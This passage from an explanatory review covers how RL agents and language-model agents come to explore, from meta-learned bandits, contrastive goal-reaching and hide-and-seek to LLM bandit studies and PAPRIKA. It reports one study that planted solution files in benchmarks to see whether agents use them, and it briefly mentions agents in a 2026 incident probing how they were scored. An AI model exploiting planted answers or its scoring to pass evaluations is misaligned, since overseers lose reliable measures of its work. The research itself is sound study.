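As a simple example, suppose that a lever's payoff doesn't vary within an episode, so one pull reveals μ, and that T is 100. If σ_p is 1, the uncertain lever is better than the safe one in about 16% of episodes. Knowing which episodes these are adds an average of about 0.083 per pull, or 8.2 over the remaining 99 pulls, which far exceeds the average loss of 1 from trying the uncertain lever once. If σ_p is 0.5, the uncertain lever is better in only about 2% of episodes, and the same knowledge adds only 0.42 in total, so the agent should never pull that lever.

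If single payoffs vary a lot, the best policy may also be to ignore the lever, even in a world where it is often better. The agent may need so many pulls to estimate μ that it has little time left to use the estimate.

Lange and Sprekeler trained networks with memory under many combinations of σ_p and σ_l. They then tested the networks in episodes where the uncertain lever was always worse, so any pull of it had to be exploration. Much as the formula predicts, the networks explored under some conditions and not at all under others, with a sharp boundary between the two. With longer lifetimes, they explored under more conditions.

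This is good evidence that the networks' exploration depends on the reward it brings. But each condition had its own networks, so the experiment shows what training produces under each one, not that a single agent weighs the benefits and drawbacks of exploring each time.

In a second experiment, the agent moved around a small maze with three kinds of goal. The smallest reward was always in the same place, the medium one could be in any of 5 places, and the largest could be in any of 11. Each time the agent reached a goal, it collected the reward and returned to the start, so it could go back to a goal it had found and collect the reward again. Agents trained with short lifetimes walked straight to the small reward every time. Those with longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those with the longest lifetimes searched for the large one.

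These agents did worse when their lifetime in the test differed from the one in training. An agent trained with a lifetime of 10 steps kept collecting the small reward when it was given 100, although it had plenty of time to search. It had no reason to expect the extra steps, but its behavior suggests that training had taught these agents to act in ways that suited their training lifetimes, rather than to work out the value of information afresh in each episode.

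### Repeated tasks, memory and foresight

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) proposes three conditions that an agent needs to explore without a bonus: tasks that repeat, so that information stays useful; memory, so that the agent can use that information; and training that gives early actions credit for rewards in later episodes.

The experiment used a language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, adapted to estimate the value of each action from a record of earlier actions, observations and rewards. The model's input was these records, so the results are only weak evidence of how it would behave in conversation. After each episode, the task changed with probability 1/n, so each task lasted n episodes on average. There were two kinds of task, a bandit with three levers and Frozen Lake, a grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without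 falling into a hole.

The table gives the average reward in each, on a scale where an agent acting at random scores 0 and an agent that already knows the best actions scores 1.

| Average episodes per task (n) | Three levers | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

With 30 episodes per task, the agent did better on the levers than two standard methods that explore by design. ε-greedy scored 0.499. Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible payoff for each lever given the results so far and pulls the lever with the highest draw, scored 0.614.

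Reducing the agent's memory also lowered its scores. On the levers, it still scored 0.547 with a memory of 64 tokens (the units of text that the model reads) but only −0.052 with 32. Frozen Lake has longer episodes and needs more memory, and the agent's score there fell from 0.670 with 1,024 tokens to 0.120 with 256.

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears without repeated tasks or without memory. This is plausible, but their scores measure reward rather than exploration, so they don't quite show it. When the task changes after every episode, nothing the agent learns can help it, so even an agent that explores constantly will score about 0. Thompson sampling fell to −0.066 in that condition, although it was still exploring. An agent that forgets what it finds will also score badly, however much it explores. Lange and Sprekeler's count of exploratory pulls is better evidence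 that exploration itself disappears.

Surprisingly, in the third condition, training the agent to value only the reward of the current episode made no appreciable difference to its score on the levers. In Frozen Lake, it lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.408, which is still well above random. Rentschler and Roberts hypothesize that variation in the model's outputs works like an approximate form of Thompson sampling, which would let the agent explore without any plan to use the information.

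They also trained the agent entirely on records of random actions and filled its memory with random play before each test. The agent therefore never had to discover through its own choices that exploring increases reward, because the training records contained examples of both exploring and not exploring.

### Why training can fail to find exploration

An agent that learns from its own choices may never discover that exploring would earn it more reward. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks in conditions where exploring was still the best policy, but close to the boundary beyond which it was not. Some networks learned to explore, while others never pulled the uncertain lever. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks adopted similar strategies.

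This can happen in the first example if a network sometimes tries the unknown option but hasn't yet learned to respond to what it finds. If it always goes back to the known option, it loses 0.2 on each try. If it keeps choosing the unknown option regardless of the result, it loses 0.2 on every turn. Either way, training makes it less likely to try the unknown option. Trying the option can increase the network's reward only if it responds differently to good and bad results, and it can learn to do this only in episodes in which it has tried the option. If it gives up too early, it stops getting the experience from which it could have learned what the option was worth.

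Lange and Sprekeler pushed their networks towards random behaviour early in training, then gradually removed the push. They found this important for training the networks at all. It probably kept the networks trying the uncertain lever long enough to learn how to use the results.

The problem should be worse when exploring lowers the reward at first. If learning about an option takes 20 bad turns in a row, a network has to get through all of them, remember what happened and act on it before its total reward improves. A policy that does only half of this gets less reward than one that never explores. Exploring for all 20 turns may be the best policy, but every small step towards it from never exploring could lower the reward.

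### Does a capable mind have to be curious?

These experiments bear on the argument that any very capable AI would be curious because it would have to learn about the world. Some people who expect this also hope that such an AI would want to keep humans around as something interesting to study. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares (2023) replies that this reasoning confuses curiosity as a pleasure that people value for its own sake, as a drive that evolution gave them, and as a set of behaviours that help in figuring things out. An AI would probably need the behaviours, such as noticing when something surprises it and investigating until it has an explanation, but it wouldn't necessarily have the drive or value the discoveries for themselves.

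In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a mind can get the practical benefits of curiosity by calculating the value of information, without taking any delight in discovery. They say a mind that already makes this calculation has no reason to add the delight. They compare adding it to taking a drug that makes you happy whenever you open a car door. The drug wouldn't help you get to the shops, and you might end up opening and closing the door instead of going.

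An obvious objection is that people often benefit from investigating things that no calculation would have picked out. Somebody might dig up an odd patch of soil just to see what is there, and find treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a mind could notice how often such investigations turn out to be useful and adopt a policy of investigating when it takes little effort. For example, it could always check a strange squawking from the bathroom, but look at discoloured soil only when it has time. They add that human curiosity is a poor guide to what is useful, since many people find stories about Thor more interesting than the mathematics of lightning.

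They think a superintelligence would most likely seek information through purely instrumental calculation, but they don't consider this guaranteed. Language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did, and an AI rewarded early on for random exploration might develop instincts about what to investigate. They also think an AI with a curiosity drive might replace it with something more efficient if it got the chance.

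A commenter replying to Soares argues that curiosity is a learned capability like any other, so it emerges when, and only when, it helps an agent earn reward. According to this commenter, it needs an environment with enough novelty, but not so much that nothing the agent learns stays useful. It also needs an agent that can use what it learns, has a memory, and lives long enough to earn back the reward it gives up while learning. The experiments fit this well, especially Lange and Sprekeler's bandits, where exploration depended on the agent's lifetime. But some networks there never explored even though exploring would have earned them more reward, so usefulness isn't always enough.

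This doesn't contradict Soares, because the commenter also says that an agent trained this way may look curious while placing no intrinsic value on information. The commenter adds that many artificial agents may not need to explore much individually, because they can learn from recordings of humans or share what they find with copies of themselves. A large group could explore well if each member stubbornly acted on a different theory of the world and the group learned from those that succeeded. Rentschler and Roberts' agent, which learned from records of random play, is a simple example of learning from others.

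Others expect a drive to be necessary, or nearly so. Steven Byrnes, in his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, lists an innate curiosity drive among the plausible essentials for general intelligence. Another commenter on Soares's post accepts that a superintelligence could arrive at curious behaviour by planning, but asks how it would become superintelligent in the first place. An agent that is still learning can't calculate the value of information well, and a curiosity drive would give it something to learn from in the meantime.

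Evidence from sparse-reward tasks partly supports this objection. Every pull in the bandit experiments produced a payoff, and the agents in Lange and Sprekeler's maze could always get a small reward nearby. In Pathak and colleagues' VizDoom maze, by contrast, only agents with a curiosity bonus found the vest when they started far from it. If an agent almost never gets a reward during training, it can't learn from the task's reward that information is useful.

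However, this is an argument about training, and a bonus used in training could become a lasting drive in the trained agent but doesn't have to. Designers can also get past the early stage in other ways, such as starting with a model trained on human text or giving the agent easier tasks first. The objection does make it likely that something other than the task's reward will have to get exploration started in hard environments.

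We might also expect something like a drive because the exact calculation is intractable outside simple problems. Any real agent will need shortcuts, and a shortcut can look like a preference for the unknown. In the first example, suppose an agent adds 0.25 to its estimate for any option it hasn't tried. It then values the unknown option at 0.55 and tries it, however many turns there are. If every training episode has three turns or more, this agent gets exactly as much reward as one that does the full calculation, so training on reward won't favor either one.

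The two agents would behave differently in other conditions. With one turn left, the agent with the fixed preference tries the unknown option anyway and loses 0.2 on average. If the known option gives a reward of 0.9, it never tries the unknown one, although trying it would increase the expected total reward if the agent has at least 22 turns. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a sufficiently capable agent to notice such mistakes and correct them. That expectation seems reasonable for an agent that regards the preference as a shortcut to reward, but an agent that had come to value novelty for its own sake would not see the lost 0.2 as a mistake.

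The experiments show that agents can seek information in small problems without any bonus for it, which supports Soares's claim that the behaviour doesn't require a curiosity drive. But the trained networks don't seem to calculate the value of information the way he and Yudkowsky describe, at least when the networks' lifetime changes. So it's still unclear which kind of agent tends to result from training. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the first AIs able to investigate what they don't understand will probably use neither human-style curiosity nor a pure calculation of the value of information.

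## Can exploration be a by-product of how an agent learns?

An agent can also keep trying new things without being rewarded for novelty or estimating the value of information. Suppose we show the parcel agent a picture of the desk with the parcel on it and tell it to reach that state in every episode. It gets no reward, either for deliveries or for progress, and until its first delivery it has no example of how to reach the goal. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024) reports that agents trained this way explored purposefully long before they first reached the goal.

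### One hard goal

The method, single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning, repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts for an episode, always with the same goal, and the algorithm stores what happened.
2. The algorithm takes a stored state and action, together with a state from later in the same episode. One network turns the state and action into a list of numbers, or vector, and another does the same for the later state. Training makes these two vectors more alike, and makes them less like vectors from elsewhere in the store.
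3. The algorithm adjusts the policy to favour actions whose vectors are most like the vector of the goal.

The algorithm scores how alike two vectors are by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results, so (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) score 0.6. States that often lead to one another get high scores, so an action with a high score for the goal should make the agent likely to reach it. But until the agent has reached the goal, the goal isn't among the stored states, and no data supports its scores. Liu and colleagues say this was one reason they first expected the method to work poorly.

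They tested it on three tasks with a simulated robot arm (putting a lid on a box, moving a block to another bin and inserting a peg into a hole) and on a spiral maze. A policy that acted at random never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of each arm task or 400,000 of the maze. The trained agents first succeeded after an average of 3,197 trials with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze.

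In each arm task, the agent first learned to move its hand to different places, then to nudge and slide the object, and then to pick it up. It also did things not directly connected to the goal, such as flipping the lid over or knocking the peg against the box. Liu and colleagues counted the different positions the object had been in. The count rose early in training and began to level off once the agent succeeded reliably. An observer could easily describe this as curiosity that fades when the agent has learned enough.

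Agents that practised on human-chosen goals ranging from easy to hard succeeded considerably less often. Agents also failed to explore effectively when a single network computed the score directly from the state, action and goal, instead of comparing two vectors. Liu and colleagues could not explain why.

### Why visited places stop looking like the goal

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, proposed an explanation. Under certain assumptions, contrastive training makes the vector of an action match the average vector of the states that follow it. A policy that favours actions like the goal is then maximising the expected value of:

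ψ(s₀)·ψ(g) + γ ψ(s₁)·ψ(g) + γ² ψ(s₂)·ψ(g) + …

Here ψ(s) is the vector for state s, g is the goal and γ is the discount factor. This is the formula for the return, with similarity to the goal in place of the reward. This reward follows from how the policy learns, and nobody added it to the training.

At the start of training, all states have nearly the same vector, so they are all similar to the goal. Similarity to the goal then falls for the states the agent visits. Suppose the goal's vector is (1, 0), states on one trip have the vector (0.8, 0.6), and states on another have (0.8, −0.6). Both trips have a similarity of 0.8 to the goal. The networks are trained, in effect, to identify which trip a state came from, and the probability of each answer is proportional to e raised to its score. For a state from the first trip, the right answer scores 1 and the wrong one 0.28, so the right answer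 gets a probability of 67%. If the vectors change to (0, 1) and (0, −1), the wrong answer scores −1 and the right one gets 88%, while both trips' similarity to the goal falls to 0.

The shared 0.8 does not help tell the trips apart. Because each vector has a fixed length of 1, it also limits the size of the part that differs. Training therefore removes the shared part, and the similarity to the goal drops to zero.

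Places the agent hasn't visited aren't part of this comparison, so their similarity stays high. If the corridor has fallen from 0.8 to 0.1 and an unopened side room is still at 0.8, the parcel agent will go into the side room. If the desk isn't there, the room's similarity falls too, and the agent moves on. Once the agent reaches the desk, its experience includes the desk as a later state, and training raises the similarity between the desk and the states along the route. The agent then repeats the route, whereas a count-based bonus would have kept shrinking there.

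The proof that similarity falls to zero assumes that the goal's vector stays fixed and that all vectors have length 1, but Liu and colleagues did not fix the length in the original method. Experiments support the explanation under less idealized conditions. When Bastankhah and colleagues made an agent always travel in one direction, similarity fell along its path. In the robot task with the block and bins, they also saw similarity fall in regions after the agent had visited them often.

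To find out whether the effect depends on neural networks, they built a version that stores 16 numbers for each state in a table and already knows what each action will do. The agent had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between three places without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the agent reached the goal, the more it visited a state, the less similar that state tended to become to the goal. Afterwards, the relation reversed. The mechanism therefore works without a neural network.

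The exploration seems to depend on the short vectors. When the researchers instead stored a separate similarity for every pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience to find the goal. They attribute the difference to "low-rank" representations, in which short vectors generate all the similarities. With three disks, the puzzle has 27 states and so 27 × 27 = 729 pairs, but the vectors contain only 27 × 16 = 432 numbers. Changing one state's vector changes its similarity to nearly every other state, including a goal the agent has never reached. When each pair has its own number, training on visited states doesn't change the numbers for the goal, which probably explains the slow exploration.

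A neural network can still help because it also tends to lower the similarity of places near the visited ones, so the agent doesn't have to check every nearby place.

### Redirecting the exploration

If similarity to the goal drives the agent, changing that similarity should change where it goes. Bastankhah and colleagues tested this in a maze of four rooms. They first assigned the goal's vector to a patch in one room. The agent then visited that room far more often, and it frequently detoured to the patch even on trips where it reached the real goal.

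They then gave every state in one room the exact opposite of the goal's vector. The agent avoided the room during training and testing, and found other ways to the goal. We might similarly keep the parcel agent out of a room with dangerous machinery without designing a penalty. The researchers call these results preliminary, however. Somebody has to know beforehand which states are dangerous, and low similarity only makes a room unattractive, so the agent might still enter if every other route looked worse.

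Similarity to the goal also isn't enough for very long tasks. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026) reports that contrastive reinforcement learning did about as well as the paper's new method at stacking two cubes, but fell behind as the towers grew. The new method also uses the vectors to plan intermediate stages, and it learned to build towers of up to eight cubes. Agents with a curiosity bonus or random network distillation never completed the eight-cube task in a billion steps. Benjamin Eysenbach is an author of all three of these papers, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

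### Unstable policies and competing agents

Learning can also produce new behaviour because it is unstable. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that in a typical Atari setup, a few updates change which action looks best in a large fraction of states. They suggest that this churn works as a form of exploration, and that the random actions of ε-greedy matter less than people expected. But the changes don't seem to be directed at what the agent has yet to learn, so this is exploration without information-seeking. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) treats churn largely as a problem and looks for ways to limit its harm to learning.

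Competition is a more powerful source of new behaviour. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders get a reward of 1 if the seekers can't see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers can't move and neither team gets a reward. Agents can push objects and lock them in place, but they get no reward for doing so or for exploring.

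At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. Another 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. Within 10 million more, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there. The researchers expected no further strategies, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built anything.

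When one team finds something that works, the other team's old behaviour earns less reward, and training strengthens whatever variation does better. Neither team needs an interest in new strategies for this to happen. The training objective also included a small term encouraging random actions, which helps supply the variations. If the seekers stopped learning, we would expect the hiders to settle on one good defence and repeat it.

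The process also depended on variety in the games. With one agent per team, a fixed set of boxes, fixed starting positions and no walls, only two stages appeared.

Baker and colleagues compared these agents with others that received only a novelty bonus. When a count-based bonus depended only on where the boxes were, the agents moved and pushed boxes a lot. When it depended on everything the agents could observe, they moved much less and, by comparison, hardly pushed the boxes. Random network distillation did slightly better than counting in that setting. The researchers conclude that a count-based bonus requires a designer to pick out the interesting features by hand, while competition does not. This seems a little generous to competition, since they also chose a game in which boxes and ramps are useful. Movement is also only a rough measure of meaningful exploration.

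The researchers also trained the agents further on five new tasks. Agents from hide-and-seek did slightly better on three of them than agents trained with a count-based bonus or from scratch. They did slightly worse than the agents trained with the bonus on a task that involved counting hidden boxes, and they learned to build a shelter around an object more slowly than agents that started from scratch. These results are weak evidence that hide-and-seek produced generally useful skills, although it did produce impressive strategies.

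### When "it seeks novelty" makes the wrong prediction

In the plain four-room maze, the single-goal agent is well described as seeking novelty. Bastankhah and colleagues found that it visited more of the maze than an agent that used random network distillation and also got a reward for reaching the goal. They then changed what the agents could explore. In one version, a number in the agent's observations varied at random whenever it was in a certain room, like a noisy television. In another, the agent could move freely in an extra dimension that didn't help it reach the goal. The table shows the share of possible states each agent visited in 300,000 steps, counting each random value in the noisy room as a different state.

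| Maze | Single-goal agent | Random network distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 82% |
| Random number in one room | 36% | 91% |
| Useless extra dimension | 40% | 65% |

The single-goal agent ignored most of the irrelevant novelty. The agent with the bonus spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room, even after it had found the goal.

The two descriptions can predict different behavior even without added noise. Suppose the parcel agent has never opened either of two doors, and its vectors represent the room behind one as much like the desk and the room behind the other as nothing like it. If the agent seeks novelty, it should explore both rooms, since they are equally new, but if it seeks similarity to the goal, it should enter only the first.

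Bastankhah and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with the tabular agent and a goal that didn't exist in the maze. At the start, the vectors for two small patches of the maze had no similarity to the goal, while the vectors for everywhere else were similar to it. After 9,000 episodes, the agent still avoided both patches, although it had never visited either. An agent that pursued a new random goal in each episode entered them.

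## Do language-model agents look for information that their tasks need?

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes an action, such as a search or a command, and a program runs it and adds the result to the text that the model reads before acting again. An agent may look for information because it learned from human text in which people do so, because later training on tasks rewarded doing so, or because it was prompted to.

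### Pressing buttons in text

Researchers can give a language model a bandit problem as text. The prompt describes five buttons, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0 with its own unknown probability, and the model's goal is to get as much total reward as it can in 100 presses. The model chooses a button, and the next prompt includes the result. The model's weights stay fixed, so it can learn about the buttons only from the text in its prompt.

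Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave such problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the main version, one button gave a reward 60% of the time and the other four did so 40% of the time. A player who tries each button once and then always presses the one with the best average can miss the best button. There is a 40% chance that it gives no reward on its first press, and an 87% chance that at least one of the others does. Both happen about 35% of the time, and the player then never returns to the best button, because its average stays at 0 while the other button's average stays above 0.

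With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 behaved like this player in more than 60% of its runs, pressing the best button only a handful of times and then never again. Some other combinations of model and prompt failed in the opposite way, pressing all the buttons about equally often. The only combination that explored well was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted it should explore, asked it to reason step by step, and replaced the list of past presses with a count and an average for each button. The same prompt failed without this summary. GPT-4 could have worked out the summary from the list, so part of its trouble was probably keeping track of what it had seen.

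These results are now mainly of historical interest. Later studies have used reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them (o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1) against models that answer directly and people who had played the same two games. The first game had two levers with fixed average payoffs and ten pulls per round. The reasoning models used about as much of both directed and random exploration as people did.

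The second game had four levers and lasted 300 pulls. Each lever's average payoff drifted randomly but tended to return toward 50, with the gap halving about every 42 pulls, so a player had to keep returning to levers that had once looked bad. Reasoning increased directed exploration here too, but not to the human level. People lost less reward than the models or the standard algorithms, although the reasoning models came close to human performance in some scenarios.

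### Collecting evidence and using it

An agent can do badly on a bandit task because it didn't look for information or because it misread what it found, and its score doesn't show which. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a game in which pressing buttons earns nothing. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player gets between 2 and 15 presses, with some buttons blocked on each turn, and then has to say which button is the 90% one.

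At the start, each button has a 25% chance of being the odd one. If button A shows red, its chance rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 37.5%. If it shows green, its chance falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 3 × 0.5), or about 6%. The best strategy is to press the available button that is currently most likely to be the odd one, so a player who preferred the least-tested button would do worse.

Guiomar and colleagues locate the mistakes by calculating how often each player would have won if it had drawn the best conclusion from the evidence it collected. Suppose perfect play wins 68% of games, and a model wins 45% but would have won 60% by drawing the best conclusions from its evidence. The model loses 8 percentage points by pressing the wrong buttons (sampling loss) and 15 by drawing the wrong conclusions (inference loss).

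The 46 people who completed the experiment won about 61% of their games, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as people did, but every model chose its presses less well, and that difference was statistically significant in all but one case. Extended reasoning reduced the inference loss by an average of 10.9 points, but the sampling loss by only 3.0, in the eight models that the researchers tested with and without it.

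Too little reasoning doesn't seem to explain the gap. One open model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote more text when choosing what to press than when making its final choice, yet the reasoning helped its presses less. Reasoning still helped with the presses, though. GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of the evidence when it didn't reason, but when it did, the buttons it pressed late in long games had about a 61% chance of being the odd one, given the evidence so far.

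### When a label replaces a look

Because these agents read their tasks as text, the names of the options can affect how much they explore. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) used three options that always paid 75, 50 and 25, so trying each one once would reveal all the payoffs. The options had random codes as names in one condition and labels such as "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest" in others. These labels either matched the payoffs or had the top and bottom ones swapped. The table gives the share of the possible loss that each agent incurred, where 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst. UCB1 is a standard bandit algorithm that isn't given the labels.

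| Agent | Random codes | Correct ranks | Swapped ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

When the options were labeled with random codes, Qwen3 explored about as well as the algorithm. When the labels were swapped, it mostly kept choosing the worst option because that option was labeled the best. An agent that trusts the label would see no value in trying the other options, and a payoff of 25 doesn't contradict the label unless the agent knows the other options' payoffs. The agent may therefore be mistaken about which option is best, and we can't conclude that it undervalues information.

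The models explored much more when all the payoffs were negative, which fits this explanation, since a loss is a sign that something better may be available. Telling them that labels could mislead helped only slightly, but adding an instruction to explore helped a lot. Gemini was much less affected than the other two, except in a clothing task where it had to use knowledge about the customer. Each condition had only ten runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

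### Solutions left in plain sight

In real work, useful information is often something the agent wasn't looking for. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested how agents respond to such finds by leaving complete solutions where the agents would come across them. They used three benchmarks, Terminal-Bench (tasks on a Linux command line), SWE-Bench Verified (repairing faults in real software) and AppWorld (everyday chores in simulated apps). In the first two, the researchers put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, the help page included a command described as returning the complete solution to the task.

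The researchers call the ability to recognise and investigate such finds "environmental curiosity". They count a solution as seen once its name or description appears on the agent's screen, and as used once the agent runs any command that refers to it, even one that only opens the file. The table gives the range across three models: gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Command A Reasoning with further training on terminal tasks.

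| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The high figures for seeing the solution are weak evidence of spontaneous exploration, because the AppWorld prompt told agents to open the help page and the Terminal-Bench prompt told them to explore and to investigate every file they found. Agents that did not open solution.sh were therefore also disobeying an instruction. Without such instructions in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23% of runs, compared with 37% with them.

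On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of runs with low reasoning effort, 28% with medium and 37% with high. This was partly because it saw the file more often, but even among runs in which it saw the file, the share that used the solution rose from 18% to 46%. On AppWorld, the rate stayed close to zero at every effort level.

Giving agents a file-editing tool made them less likely to use the solution. On SWE-Bench Verified, gpt-oss-120b used it in 16% of runs when it had only a command line and 8% when it also had the editor. In a different agent program, the rate fell from 17% to 11%. Engländer and colleagues suspect that an agent with an editor starts editing before it looks around. The editor raised the success rate in every comparison even though it reduced environmental curiosity. This is an exception to their claim that settings that increase environmental curiosity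 improve ordinary performance, which did hold for the prompts they compared.

Training data also affected how often models used the planted solution. A model with further training on AppWorld tasks solved 44% of them on a single attempt, compared with 35% for a model trained on a broader range of terminal tasks. But over ten attempts, the AppWorld model used the planted solution at least once on only 27% of tasks, compared with 42% for the broadly trained model, which also solved slightly more tasks. Narrow training may have taught the AppWorld model one reliable routine at the expense of alternatives. Training on similar tasks doesn't always have this effect, since on SWE-Bench Verified a model trained on software repair used the solution more often than the one trained on terminal tasks.

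The researchers also tried three ways of training agents to pay attention to unexpected information, such as removing files partway through a task and restoring them later. None of these led agents to use the solutions more often.

### Could the agents have been avoiding a cheat?

An agent might avoid the solution because using it looks like cheating. A low rate of use would then show restraint rather than a lack of curiosity.

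Engländer and colleagues also checked whether agents thought the solution was a trap. They used GLM-4.7 to sort the runs into five categories based on what each agent wrote in the three turns after seeing the solution. GLM-4.7 found no run in which an agent rejected the solution as suspicious. In 0.2% to 4.9% of the runs, depending on the model and benchmark, the agent said it preferred its own approach. Most often, the agent never mentioned the solution.

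None of the five categories was for agents that thought using the solution would be cheating. An agent that wrote this would probably have been counted among the few that preferred their own approach. But in 45% of the Terminal-Bench runs where gpt-oss-120b didn't use the solution, it mentioned the solution and then moved on. In some of these runs it may have been avoiding cheating without saying so, since a model's written reasoning needn't contain everything that affects its choices.

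In the same study, when the prompt told gpt-oss-120b to find the file and run it, the model did so in 95% of runs. The researchers take this as evidence that the model can use a solution but doesn't investigate it unprompted. But the instruction also gives permission, so a model that had avoided the file because using it seemed like cheating would behave the same way.

Renaming the file is a better test. An agent that avoids solution.sh because of its name should be willing to open README.md. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b opened or used the planted file in 37.5% of runs when it was named README.md and 37.1% when it was named solution.sh. Restraint also doesn't easily explain the effect of reasoning, unless models that reason longer are less reluctant to use a planted solution. Inattention therefore seems the better explanation for most of the runs. To settle the matter, researchers could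 plant something useful that is clearly acceptable to use, such as a note about a fault in one of the tools.

Agents in this study did look for information by listing files, opening help pages and reading code, but they mostly failed to change course when they came across something valuable that they hadn't been looking for. An agent with either instrumental or terminal curiosity would have reason to open the file, since it takes one command. All the models in the study were open-weight, and the strongest commercial models might behave differently.

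### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of interactive games without instructions. An agent has to find out by acting what its moves do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games.

The best score by a frontier model was at first 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation's July report, *Claude Opus 5*, gives a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

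The two September scores come from different harnesses, the programs that connect the model to the game. The lower score is from the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, so it's the one to compare with other models' scores. The higher score is from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text available to the model. An agent that discovers what a move does may need that information many moves later. Better context management probably helps keep it available, much as a longer memory raised the scores of Rentschler and Roberts' agent.

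The rise from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months is good evidence that language models can explore an unfamiliar environment. But a score in these games also depends on memory, planning and drawing the right conclusions, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing more informative moves. In Guiomar and colleagues' game, reasoning helped much more with drawing conclusions than with choosing what to press, and the same could be true here.

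Agents can also look for information that their task doesn't call for. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents in a July 2026 security incident seemed to be trying mainly to understand how they were being scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

### Training agents to ask better questions

Designers can train a language model to seek information without rewarding it for obtaining information. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Training a Generally Curious Agent* with a method called PAPRIKA. They wrote ten groups of text games in which the agent has to uncover something hidden, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship, a murder mystery and a bandit problem.

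The model plays each game many times, with settings that make its choices more varied than usual. The researchers then pair its best attempt, one that succeeded in the fewest turns, with a randomly chosen attempt that failed or took much longer. Training raises this quantity:

σ(β log[P(better)/P₀(better)] − β log[P(worse)/P₀(worse)])

P is the probability that the model now gives to its own moves in an attempt, P₀ is the probability it gave them before this training, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. When training starts, P equals P₀, so the result is 0.5. If β is 1 and the model becomes twice as likely to make the better attempt and half as likely to make the worse one, the result is 0.8. Training to raise this result can lower the probability of both attempts, so the researchers add a second term that directly favours the better one.

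Quick success depends on gaining information, although this formula doesn't measure information directly. In a game of twenty questions with 1,000 equally likely answers, asking whether the answer is an apple yields about 0.01 bits on average, while a question that splits the answers evenly yields 1 bit. Attempts that include questions like the even split tend to finish sooner, so training makes such questions more likely. Tajwar and colleagues report that the trained models also did better on groups of games that weren't used in their training.

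The PAPRIKA paper describes its method as closely related to meta-reinforcement learning. But unlike Lange and Sprekeler's small networks, a language model can already ask sensible questions before this training begins, so it is less likely to completely miss the benefits of exploring. Even so, PAPRIKA can only strengthen good strategies that appear in some of the model's attempts.

PAPRIKA can also choose which games to practise. It favours groups of games whose scores vary a lot relative to their average. For a game scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, this measure is 3 when the model wins 10% of the time, 1 when it wins half the time and 0 when it always wins. Like a reward for learning progress, the measure directs training towards games where there is something to learn, but it affects only the choice of games, and the agent never receives it as a reward.

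### Adding a bonus

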